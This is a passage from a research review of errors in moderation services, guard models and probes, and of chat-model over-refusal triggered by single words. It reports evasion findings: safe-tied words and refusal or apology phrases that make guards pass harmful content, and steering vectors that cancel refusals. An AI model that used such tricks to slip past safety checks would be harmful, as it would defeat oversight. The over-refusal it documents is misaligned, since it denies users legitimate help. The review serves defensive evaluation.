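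All five services over-flagged counter-speech and missed implicit hate. Only Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had errors in the category for reclaimed terms. These figures are shares of errors and depend on what the datasets contain, so Google and Perspective may still mishandle such terms. Perspective had flagged most of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs, and some similar errors may fall under the broader category for slurs.

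Harmless profanity accounted for few of the false positives, which is consistent with the HateCheck results. Words that name a group caused more of them for most services. On ToxiGen, words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" were among those that contributed most to misses, so pleasant words seem to have made some hateful statements look harmless. These estimates come only from misclassified texts, so they don't show how often a pleasant word would change a verdict.

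The labels were also uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues judged 2% to 13% of each service's supposed false positives to be hateful, and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless. They couldn't classify a further 9% to 18%.

### Flag rates by group and after rewording

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested Perspective and services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai on Jigsaw comments that mention a gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and on 1,147 political comments from Reddit.

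Their main measure of fairness was demographic parity. If Ŷ = 1 means that a service flags a comment, and G is the group, the gap is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = minority) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = majority)|.

A gap of zero means the service flags both groups' comments equally often. The gaps for OpenAI's service were 3.3 percentage points for disability, 5.1 for ethnicity, 7.4 for gender and 13.2 for sexual orientation. The other services' gaps were also largest for sexual orientation.

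These gaps don't measure wrongful flags, because comments that mention one group may include more real abuse than comments that mention another. The writer of a comment also may not belong to the group it mentions. Achara and Chhabra partly address the difference in abuse by repeating the comparison using only comments that a separate classifier rated as negative towards the group.

Google's service appeared fairest, but it also flagged far more comments than the others, and a service that flagged everything would have perfect demographic parity. Google's labels include subjects such as religion and health, and Achara and Chhabra counted a comment as unsafe if any label scored at least 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made Perspective's results fairer and Google's less fair.

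Achara and Chhabra also tested whether small changes in wording changed the verdicts. They translated one sentence of each comment into German and back, and separately had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the comments. The table shows how much each service's overall flag rate changed, in percentage points, as a range across five sets of comments.

| Change | OpenAI | Perspective | Google | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
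| Translation and back | 4.7–5.7 | 1.3–2.6 | 2.8–6.4 | 1.7–2.9 |
| Paraphrase | 20.1–31.8 | 7.3–14.4 | 8.8–17.4 | 5.4–12.8 |

These figures may understate how many individual verdicts changed, since a new flag on one comment cancels out a lost flag on another. Most changes after paraphrasing were from unsafe to safe, except with Google's service. OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before paraphrasing.

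Paraphrasing sometimes replaced offensive words with milder ones, so some of the comments may have become less harmful. When Achara and Chhabra checked 300 harmful comments by hand, they judged that 35 had become harmless, too few to account for most of the lost flags on the Reddit comments. But their check used only two categories, so it could miss insults that became less hurtful without becoming harmless. The experiment shows that the services are sensitive to wording, but not how much of that sensitivity is a mistake.

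### Eleven languages and a native-speaker standard

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston proposed a way to compare detectors with people. Their October 2026 paper argues that systems should recognise harmful behaviour instead of harmful vocabulary. All three have a commercial interest in this conclusion through Tuteliq, which develops such systems. Sabadin is its chief executive, Harding is its chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser. They declared this interest and did not test any Tuteliq product.

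A later audit took two sets of sentences in eleven languages from HateCheck and its multilingual version. The first had 882 to 973 harmless sentences per language that resemble hate speech, such as counter-speech, negated hate and harmless profanity. The second had 138 to 145 examples of implicit hate per language, with no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. A system that reacts to conspicuous words will tend to misclassify both sets.

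They tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained in 17 languages. For each one, they calculated the AUC for ranking implicit hate above harmless look-alikes. This measure does not depend on any threshold, and for a yes-or-no verdict it equals balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of hateful sentences flagged + share of harmless sentences passed).

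This allowed Sabadin and colleagues to compare the systems with the individual native speakers who had labelled the sentences. They counted a system as worse than the annotators if the entire 95% interval for the difference favoured the annotators. The table gives the results for six of the languages, where 0.50 is the score expected by chance.

| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
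|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Dutch | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell short of the standard for their language. The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and all three guard models in French. The French standard was unusually low because annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes as hateful. The English standard may be too high, since HateCheck kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed, but 46 of the 50 combinations in other languages also fell short.

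The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic and Hindi they were little or no better. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 9% of the implicit hate in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi.

Some differences between languages would arise by chance, so Sabadin and colleagues shuffled the results among languages to see how large a gap to expect. The 8B model's highest and lowest miss rates were 68.6 percentage points apart, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so it detected harmful content much less reliably in some languages than in others. Its false positive rates differed by 11.2 points, about what chance would produce.

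Looking only at false positives would be misleading. The word list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, but only because its Hindi entries were in a different script from the test sentences. It also missed all the implicit hate.

### Whether both errors have one cause

Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection both come from judging a text by its form instead of by what it does. Loosening a detector to help people whose speech it wrongly flags may therefore leave the same people less protected from abuse.

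The word list supports this most clearly. Much of the implicit hate it caught contained words such as "gay" or "black", and the same words caused its false positives. In languages where it flagged more harmless sentences, it tended to miss less implicit hate (the rank correlation between the two error rates was −0.91). In English it flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the implicit hate, while in Arabic it flagged 4% and missed 100%. Which error was more common depended largely on how many of the language's words were on the list.

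The evidence is weaker for the guard models. A model can fall short of native speakers because it reacts to surface form or because it understands the language imperfectly. The count of 51 includes the word list's 0.43 in English and PolyGuard's 0.87 as the same kind of failure, although PolyGuard clearly uses information that the word list does not. Poor understanding is an especially plausible explanation in Arabic and Hindi, where all three guard models were close to chance. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language (69%) and missed more implicit hate there (16%) than in any language except Hindi.

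The test also went beyond the guard models' normal use, which is classifying requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Such a policy might reasonably treat quoted hate as unsafe even when the writer condemns it. The harmless sentences were also not matched one by one with the implicit hate, so the two sets differed in more than their purpose.

Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that they largely infer who suffers from both errors. The best evidence of over-flagging concerns dialects of English, while the best evidence of under-protection concerns languages with little training data. PolyGuard's results in Arabic are a rare case of one system making both errors unusually often in the same language.

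Sabadin and colleagues did not test the other half of their argument, that a system built to recognise behaviour would make fewer errors and spread them more evenly across languages. By behaviour they mean acts such as asking for secrecy, demanding money or isolating someone from friends. In their example, a 13-year-old receives a message asking them not to tell their mother about a chat. An unknown adult could send it, but so could an older sibling planning a surprise, in identical words. To distinguish them, a system would need to know who sent the message and what came before it, which means analysing more private conversation. They know of no public dataset with pairs of messages like these for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

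## Keyword and courtesy shortcuts in guard models

IBM's platform for running language models, watsonx.ai, filters hate, abuse and profanity by default. According to IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, a classifier splits the user's input into sentences and scores each from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain inappropriate content. If a score reaches the customer's threshold, the model never receives the input, and the user sees a rejection notice. The filter also checks the model's output. It works only in English, and customers can turn it off by setting the threshold to 1.

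### Profanity as a rule and profanity as evidence

IBM counts "expletives, insults, or sexually explicit language" as profanity, regardless of the writer's intent. A filter that follows this rule works as intended when it blocks a question about how to cancel a contract because the question contains swearing. A company might want such a rule to keep swearing out of its transcripts.

Profanity is evidence of malice only if people who swear are more likely to want help with something harmful. Researchers can test that assumption by counting a guard model's false positives and misses on real requests. A filter that enforces a ban on profanity doesn't rely on the assumption, because it only has to detect profanity.

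The person with the contract gets no answer in either case. Rude comments are usually hidden because they upset other readers, but that reason hardly applies to a message that only a language model would read. A courteous request for dangerous instructions may contain no hate, abuse or profanity. IBM offers a second filter, based on its guard model Granite Guardian, that also checks for violence, unethical behaviour and attempts to manipulate the model, but customers have to switch it on.

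The developers of HaloGuard, an open guard model, chose to score a bare insult to the chatbot near zero. *HaloGuard 1.0* explains that such an insult does not ask for anything harmful.

Models sometimes mix judgements about wording with judgements about harm, even when their instructions separate the two. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models one narrow criterion at a time. One criterion covered only a text's appearance, classing it as unsafe if it contained sensitive expressions that were explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. Some models still flagged inoffensive, positively worded texts. Under another criterion, some blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure. These are selected errors, so they don't show how often this happens.

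Guard models do more than match text against a list of bad words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three of them with filters that developers use to clean training text. All three guards' verdicts correlated only weakly with those of three filters, including the Hatebase word list and the HateBERT classifier. Among sentences that no filter flagged, a third of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned privacy. Even a guard that ignores slurs may depend on other words.

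### Finding and shifting the words behind a verdict

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for such words in guard models' training data. They measured how strongly each word w is tied to a label y (safe or harmful) by its local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log[p(y | w) / p(y)].

The logarithm is positive if the label is more common where the word occurs than in the data as a whole. The first factor, the frequency with which the word and the label occur together, gives more weight to common words. Suppose half the data is safe. A word that makes up 2% of the text, with 80% of its uses in safe prompts, scores about 0.0075. That is over a hundred times the score of a word that occurs only in safe prompts but makes up just 0.01% of the text. (These figures are invented.)

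In WildGuard's training data, question marks and question words were among the features most strongly associated with the safe label. Harmful prompts were more often commands, with verbs such as "write" and "create". Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to synthetic data, because language models tend to repeat sentence patterns when they generate examples. Whether a prompt is a question or a command is weak evidence of intent, since people also ask dangerous questions and give chatbots harmless commands, such as to write a birthday card.

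Tasawong and colleagues then changed the mix of words at test time in inputs to two guards, WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard. They first strung together between 1 and 100 words drawn from the 100 most strongly tied to harm. The strings were meaningless and contained no request, but both guards generally flagged more of them as they got longer. Lengthening strings of random words did not raise the rate as much. The test shows that the words influence the verdict, although blocking such meaningless strings would do little damage in practice.

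In a second test, for missed harm, Tasawong and colleagues added words tied to the safe label to 683 otherwise unchanged harmful prompts. WildGuard let through up to 20 of them and NemoGuard up to 135. Judging by their detection rates on the same benchmark, the two guards would have let through about 5 and 40 without the added words, so the words accounted for roughly 15 extra misses in WildGuard (2% of the prompts) and 95 in NemoGuard (14%).

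The word tests covered only those two guards, but Tasawong and colleagues ran six guards on six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. In the table, recall is the share of harmful prompts that a guard flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Guard | Precision, XSTest | Precision, OR-Bench | Recall, XSTest | Recall, OR-Bench |
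|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 77.9% | 52.7% | 86.5% | 59.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 95.7% | 72.5% | 77.0% | 81.8% |
| Aegis Permissive 7B | 76.3% | 43.6% | 80.7% | 89.9% |
| Aegis Defensive 7B | 70.1% | 38.6% | 89.0% | 98.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 98.4% | 39.9% | 91.5% | 99.2% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.0% | 46.1% | 92.5% | 94.2% |

Every guard's precision was at least 23 percentage points lower on OR-Bench, and WildGuard's was 58.5 points lower. If the 683 prompts are all of the benchmark's harmful prompts, WildGuard caught 678 of them and wrongly flagged about 1,020 harmless ones.

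Vocabulary may explain part of the difference in precision between XSTest and OR-Bench. In WildGuard's training data, words tied to the safe label made up 33% of the average safe prompt, and words tied to harm made up 16.5%. XSTest's harmless prompts had a similar mix (29% and 13%), but in OR-Bench the mix was reversed (15% and 30%). Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

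One result in the same data counts against a simple keyword explanation. XSTest's harmful prompts contain far more words tied to safety (36%) than to harm (13.5%), the reverse of the pattern in WildGuard's training data. A guard that only counted these words would have missed most of the prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

### Subtracting the effect of the words

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to correct WildGuard without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and ran the guard on the result. They then subtracted part of this score from the score for the original prompt:

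f_corrected(X) = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X).

Here λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are tied to a given label, and α sets the strength of the correction. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

| Correction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 93.6% |
| Words tied to harm, α = 0.6 | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| Words tied to harm, α = 1 | 75.0% | 86.3% |
| Words tied to safety, α = 1 | 65.1% | 95.0% |

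Correcting for words tied to harm reduced wrongful flags, but at full strength it raised the miss rate from 6.4% to 13.7%. Correcting for words tied to safety had the opposite effect. The words had contributed to some of WildGuard's correct verdicts as well as its wrong ones, and subtracting their influence did not make the model better at interpreting requests. Tasawong and colleagues therefore recommend better training data and methods.

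### Probes and an AUROC below 0.5

Running a second language model as a guard is slow and costly, so some developers use a probe, a small classifier that reads the chat model's internal states. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) gives the usual linear form, z = w·h + b. The vector h is a list of numbers representing the model's state after it processes the text, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. In a harm probe, a higher z means the prompt looks more harmful.

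Researchers often evaluate probes by their AUROC, which is the AUC used above for toxicity classifiers, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A probe that scores below 0.5 tends to rank benign prompts as more harmful than harmful ones.

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that probes on several language models had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label. The benign prompt then scored at least as high as the harmful one in at least nine out of ten harmful-benign pairs.

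A probe that had lost all useful information would have scored about 0.5, so the remaining text must have contained misleading cues. Perhaps the harmful prompts, without their most alarming words, consisted mainly of words that the probe had associated with safety. The result is strong evidence that vocabulary drove the scores, but weaker evidence that the probes ignored meaning, because deleting the word for a weapon can also delete what made the request harmful. A better test uses harmful and benign prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes also showed weaknesses on this test, and training on such pairs substantially improved them in a small pilot.

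In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026), removing the text that revealed a behaviour reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the task. The probes were meant to detect misconduct by the model, such as flattery or deliberate underperformance, not harmful requests.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the form of a request separately from its content. Their probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets used in training, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, the probes missed 57% to 100% of the prompts.

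GPT-4o then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests in two of the datasets, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%, so the original phrasing must have caused most of those flags. Single words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

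Other research suggests that models' internal states contain more than vocabulary. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models with only 100 labelled examples of each. But Wang and colleagues' probes also separated them almost perfectly before the data changed, so good separation alone does not show that a probe detects intent.

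*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% even on models fine-tuned to communicate in character ciphers, where familiar words no longer appear in their usual form. It also found that a few technical terms can dominate a probe's output and cause false positives on legitimate biology questions. To address this, the study trains the probe to flag a text only when several parts of it contain evidence of harmful intent.

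*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reported similarly mixed results. Its probes were trained on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless prompts, and they separated the two well on that dataset. On OR-Bench their AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a text classifier trained on the same data. The probes therefore used information that the text classifier did not, but at the default threshold they still flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this reliably, because a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's.

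### When a polite refusal comes to mean safety

Guards that check a chat model's replies can also learn to use courtesy as a shortcut. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. The dataset contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts.

| Reply to a harmful prompt | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10,651 | 0 |
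| Compliance | 2,294 | 8,341 |

All 10,651 refusals are labeled unharmful, compared with 22% of the other replies. A second dataset, GR-Train, has almost the same pattern, with 114 of its 19,750 refusals labeled harmful. Feng and colleagues trace this to how developers build such datasets. The harmless replies often come from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful replies from models without this training.

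The labels may all be correct, since a genuine refusal rarely helps anyone do harm. But a reply can contain both a refusal phrase and harmful content, as when a chat model apologises and then answers anyway. A guard that has learned to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety may pass such a reply.

To measure this, Feng and colleagues added short refusal phrases to harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. They counted a failure if a guard flagged the original reply but passed at least one of three altered versions. As a control, they added three sentences that did not refuse anything. The last column gives the failure rate after a repair they applied to seven of the guards.

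| Guard | Refusal phrases | Control sentences | Refusal phrases, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
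| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

These are shares of all 282 harmful replies in the test, including those that a guard had missed from the start. WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of them, so refusal phrases made it miss more than half of the replies it had caught. On another test set, its failure rate reached 59.4%. Smaller guards usually did worse than larger ones from the same family.

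An apology without a refusal changed 7.1% of WildGuard's verdicts, a refusal without an apology changed 21.4%, and the two together changed 37.7%. Feng and colleagues interpret the larger effect of the combination as a response to a more complete refusal. But the control sentences changed fewer than 1% of verdicts, so the apology alone seems to have counted as a sign of safety. Across the nine guards, adding an apology to the refusal raised the failure rate in six and slightly lowered it in three.

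Some of these guards also classify whether a reply is a refusal, which gives a clue to why the phrases change their verdicts. When a phrase changed the verdict to unharmful, it also changed the reply's classification to a refusal in 62% of cases for WildGuard, but only 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B. A phrase could therefore lead a guard to classify a reply as safe without also classifying it as a refusal.

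*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model that makes several predictions about a text and combines them by fixed rules. One rule sets the verdict to "safe" if the model predicts that a reply is a refusal. The paper does not report a separate test of this rule, but the guard could let a harmful reply through if it mistakes it for a refusal.

### Suppressing part of the network

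Feng and colleagues' repair removes the components of a guard that contribute most to the shortcut. These are attention heads, which move information between words, and neurons in the layers that process each word's representation. The repair leaves the guard's weights frozen while it learns a gate for each component. The gates M define a version of the network that keeps some components, and the opposite gates, 1 − M, define one that keeps only the rest. Training minimises

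L = λ₁ · L_correct(M) + λ₂ · L_shortcut(1 − M) + γ · L_sparse.

The first term rewards the retained network for reproducing the guard's correct verdicts. The second term rewards the second network for reproducing the guard's mistakes on replies with refusal phrases, and the third keeps the second network small. The researchers then permanently set the second network's components to zero. This affected between 0.7% and 8.6% of components, and the repaired guards run no slower than before.

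Most guards were trained on 300 replies where refusal phrases had caused an error, plus 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant replies. The average failure rate across the seven guards fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. It fell by similar proportions on two other test sets, and also when the phrases appeared in parts of the reply that training had not covered. The guards still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%.

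The repair increased false positives, though this barely shows in the average F1 score, which fell by only 0.3 points. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of harmful replies afterwards, up from 64%, but its F1 score fell. These figures imply that its false positive rate roughly doubled, from about 6% to 12%. The results also depended on which components the repair suppressed. When refusal phrases came at the start of the reply, suppressing only neurons in WildGuard eliminated the failures but reduced its F1 from 76% to 42%, while suppressing only attention heads left a failure rate of 16%. The neuron-only version still failed on 3.9% of replies when the phrases came at the end.

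Feng and colleagues tested the repair with the same three phrases they used to train it. Unrepaired guards also failed on three other phrasings, so a repaired guard might still react to refusals worded differently.

More varied training data may prevent the problem. The last two guards in the table were trained on Aegis2, a dataset whose developers added 5,200 harmless replies written by a language model. Some of these replies refuse, while others explain the danger, suggest an alternative or change the subject, so refusal phrases are only one of many ways for a reply to be harmless. The two guards failed barely more often with refusal phrases than with control sentences. They also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than training one model with and without the extra replies. Varied replies may not help guards judge prompts, however. NemoGuard, which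 Tasawong and colleagues attribute to the team behind Aegis2, let through many more harmful prompts containing safety-related words than WildGuard did.

### Matched pairs in HaloGuard

HaloGuard's developers at Astroware AI tried to prevent keyword shortcuts by using the same words in both harmful and harmless examples. Their data covers 2,940 narrow subcategories, most of them kinds of harm. For each harmful subcategory, they listed its surface cues (the words it shares with legitimate requests) and its "benign confusions" (the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for it). The cues for arson include "accelerant", and its benign confusions include fire investigation and fire-science education.

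A language model then wrote a harmful request and a harmless counterpart with the same topic, vocabulary and register but a different purpose. The harmless version might take a legal, historical or journalistic angle. If a word occurs equally often on both sides of such pairs, then p(y | w) = p(y), and the local mutual information that Tasawong and colleagues used is zero. Within these pairs, the word no longer helps a guard predict the label. Both halves of a pair always go into the same data split, so a guard cannot be trained on one half and tested on the other.

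Of the 1.26 million examples in *HaloGuard 1.0*, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a particular harm, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The near-harm examples address false positives in which a guard may flag a forensic question because it resembles arson. The ordinary requests address those in which it may flag an everyday question because of unusual formatting or what the paper calls an "aggressive register".

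An early version of the guard learned a new shortcut, treating non-Latin script as a sign of danger, because its developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages. It even flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. The developers then translated the harmless examples too. Because translation models tend to turn slang into formal prose, they also instructed the models to preserve each text's tone, so that formality would not become another clue to the label.

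The smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard had a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% across seven English benchmarks. Its average F1 of 90.9% was higher than that of any other open guard in the comparison, including one over 30 times its size. For the 4-billion-parameter version, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a false positive rate of 3.5% and a miss rate of 9.6% in one place, but 4.7% and 7.7% in another.

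The developers also reviewed 1,420 errors and blamed 51.5% of them on mistaken benchmark labels. Correcting those labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1% and its false positive rate to 3.2%. The developers judged the labels by their own policy, which is likely to favour a model trained on it. Still, they accepted 97% of the false positives as genuine errors.

The developers report no version trained without the pairs, so these results do not show how much the pairs contributed. The seven benchmarks do not include XSTest or OR-Bench, which would have tested the keyword problem most directly. Several benchmarks come from the same sources as prompts the developers used as style examples, although the developers kept the test portions out of training.

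In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller version of the guard flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. Balancing the labels therefore reduced the link between script and danger but did not remove it.

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to reasoning models, whose refusals can also depend on single words. They first identify the words that most affect a model's refusals. Another model then writes harmless requests containing those words, such as questions about defending a computer system, and the researchers train the reasoning model to answer them helpfully.

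### Angry requests and the limits of word tests

None of these studies isolates affect by comparing the same request in calm and angry versions. Tasawong and colleagues measure vocabulary, as does *The Illusion of Intent*. Wang and colleagues also measure sentence form, which is closer to tone but involves no particular feeling. Feng and colleagues measure courtesy in the chat model's reply, not in the user's request. IBM's filter reacts to profanity and abuse, which often accompany anger but can appear without it.

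GLiGuard's errors are the closest thing to evidence about anger. Zaratiana and colleagues trained it on WildGuard's data and examined some of the harmless prompts it flagged. One called for the punishment of "bad people", which GLiGuard classed as hate. Another said the writer would be "set back years financially" if they didn't "burn it down", which it classed as non-violent crime. It also flagged a question about the least enjoyable part of family gatherings. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute the errors to trigger words such as "punish", but some of these prompts also sound angry or negative. Because the alarming words and the mood occur together, we cannot tell from these examples which of them caused the flags. Nor can we calculate an error rate from a handful of selected errors.

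HaloGuard's developers suspected that an aggressive tone causes false positives. Both halves of each of their pairs share the same tone, which should make it a less useful clue, but they did not test whether anger still changes the verdict.

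## Which words make chat models refuse

A chat model can refuse a harmless request because of a single word in it, even when no guard model screens the conversation. Since 2023, researchers have measured such over-refusal with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. A study from November 2026 estimates how strongly each of 71,583 English words pushes a model towards refusing.

### Two tests for over-refusal

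*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied HateCheck's approach to chat models. The researchers wrote 250 harmless questions of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others place a violent act in a video game or ask what a crime is. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful questions by changing as few words as possible in the harmless ones.

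With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. Without that prompt, the figures were 14% and 16%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. Llama 2's refusals often acknowledged the harmless setting, as when it replied that it could not explain how to kill someone even in a video game. Röttger and colleagues call the cause "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models are too sensitive to certain words.

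Newer models soon answered nearly all of these questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues automated the process in *OR-Bench* (2024). A language model wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones that a chat model might still refuse. Three other models then voted on which were really harmless. This produced 80,000 requests, including a hard subset of about 1,300 that several leading models had refused. A separate set contains about 650 harmful requests. Across 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

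Some refusals in the hard subset may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the requests that passed the vote are harmful, but that could still be nearly 1,600 of the 80,000. The hard subset contains only requests that models refused, so it may include a disproportionate number of these mislabelled requests. This selection also makes refusal rates on the subset much higher than users would normally experience. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026, refused 89% of the requests in it.

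### Adding one unrelated word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how individual words affect refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They call a word "feared" if it makes a model more likely to refuse. The term does not imply that the model has an emotion.

The first experiment added one harm-related word to each of 130 requests that all eight models usually or at least sometimes answered. The word had nothing to do with the request. Each model responded to every version ten times, and another language model checked whether the responses contained a refusal. The table shows the refusal rate for the original requests and the change, in percentage points, after adding a word in each position.

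| Model | Original | Word at start | Word in middle | Word at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | +2 | 0 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | +21 | +12 | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | +34 | +21 | +46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | +37 | +21 | +49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | +10 | +8 | +29 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | +9 | +7 | +18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | +7 | +4 | +11 |

Adding one word to the end of a request raised refusal by 10 to 49 points. Among the Qwen models, the effect was strongest in the largest, so greater size did not solve the problem.

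The requests came from a dataset that labels them as harmful, so these figures are not false positive rates. A model that refuses more of them may be behaving better, though for a bad reason. The baseline was also the unchanged request rather than one with a neutral word added, so part of the increase could come from the oddness of any stray word.

### The shared internal direction

To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 requests with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had one harm-related word and one neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added both words to each request in turn and recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it began to answer. For request p and word pair w, the difference is

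D_pw = h_pw(harm word) − h_pw(neutral word).

Subtracting the neutral version removes the effect of adding just any word. The researchers then split each difference into four parts:

D_pw = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw.

Here μ is the average over all requests and word pairs, A_p is the part specific to the request, B_w is the part specific to the word, and I_pw is the remainder. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared size and B_w for only 15%. Most of the harm-related words therefore changed the model's state in much the same way. "Rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" fitted this pattern least and also had the weakest effect on refusals.

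A shared pattern could be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause, so the researchers tested it with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states while it runs. Adding 1.5 times μ to the state for an unmodified request raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, depending on the model. Subtracting the same amount from the state for a request with an added harm-related word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, cancelling 41% to 92% of the word's effect. Random vectors of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusals, but it does not establish what the direction represents.

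### Scoring 71,583 words

The next step was to use μ as a ruler. Zhang and colleagues added each of 71,583 words to the end of 48 harmless OR-Bench requests that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse. A word's score is the average distance it moves the model's state along the direction:

score(w) = average over p of [(h_p with w − h_p) · μ̂] / σ,

where μ̂ is μ scaled to length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the same measurement across the hard subset of OR-Bench. When they split the 48 requests into two halves and scored the words on each, the rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

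Sexual terms (including words for sexual abuse), slurs, and terms for violent crime ranked highest. Words for weapons and hacking also ranked high, but below these. Words that describe a style of writing ranked lowest.

The ranking depends on the requests used for the scan. A second scan used 40 ordinary requests, nearly all of which the model answered, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32. The table gives each word's percentile, where 100 is the most strongly linked to refusal.

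| Word | Requests the model tended to refuse | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| hack | 99 | 49 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| shoot | 91 | 25 |

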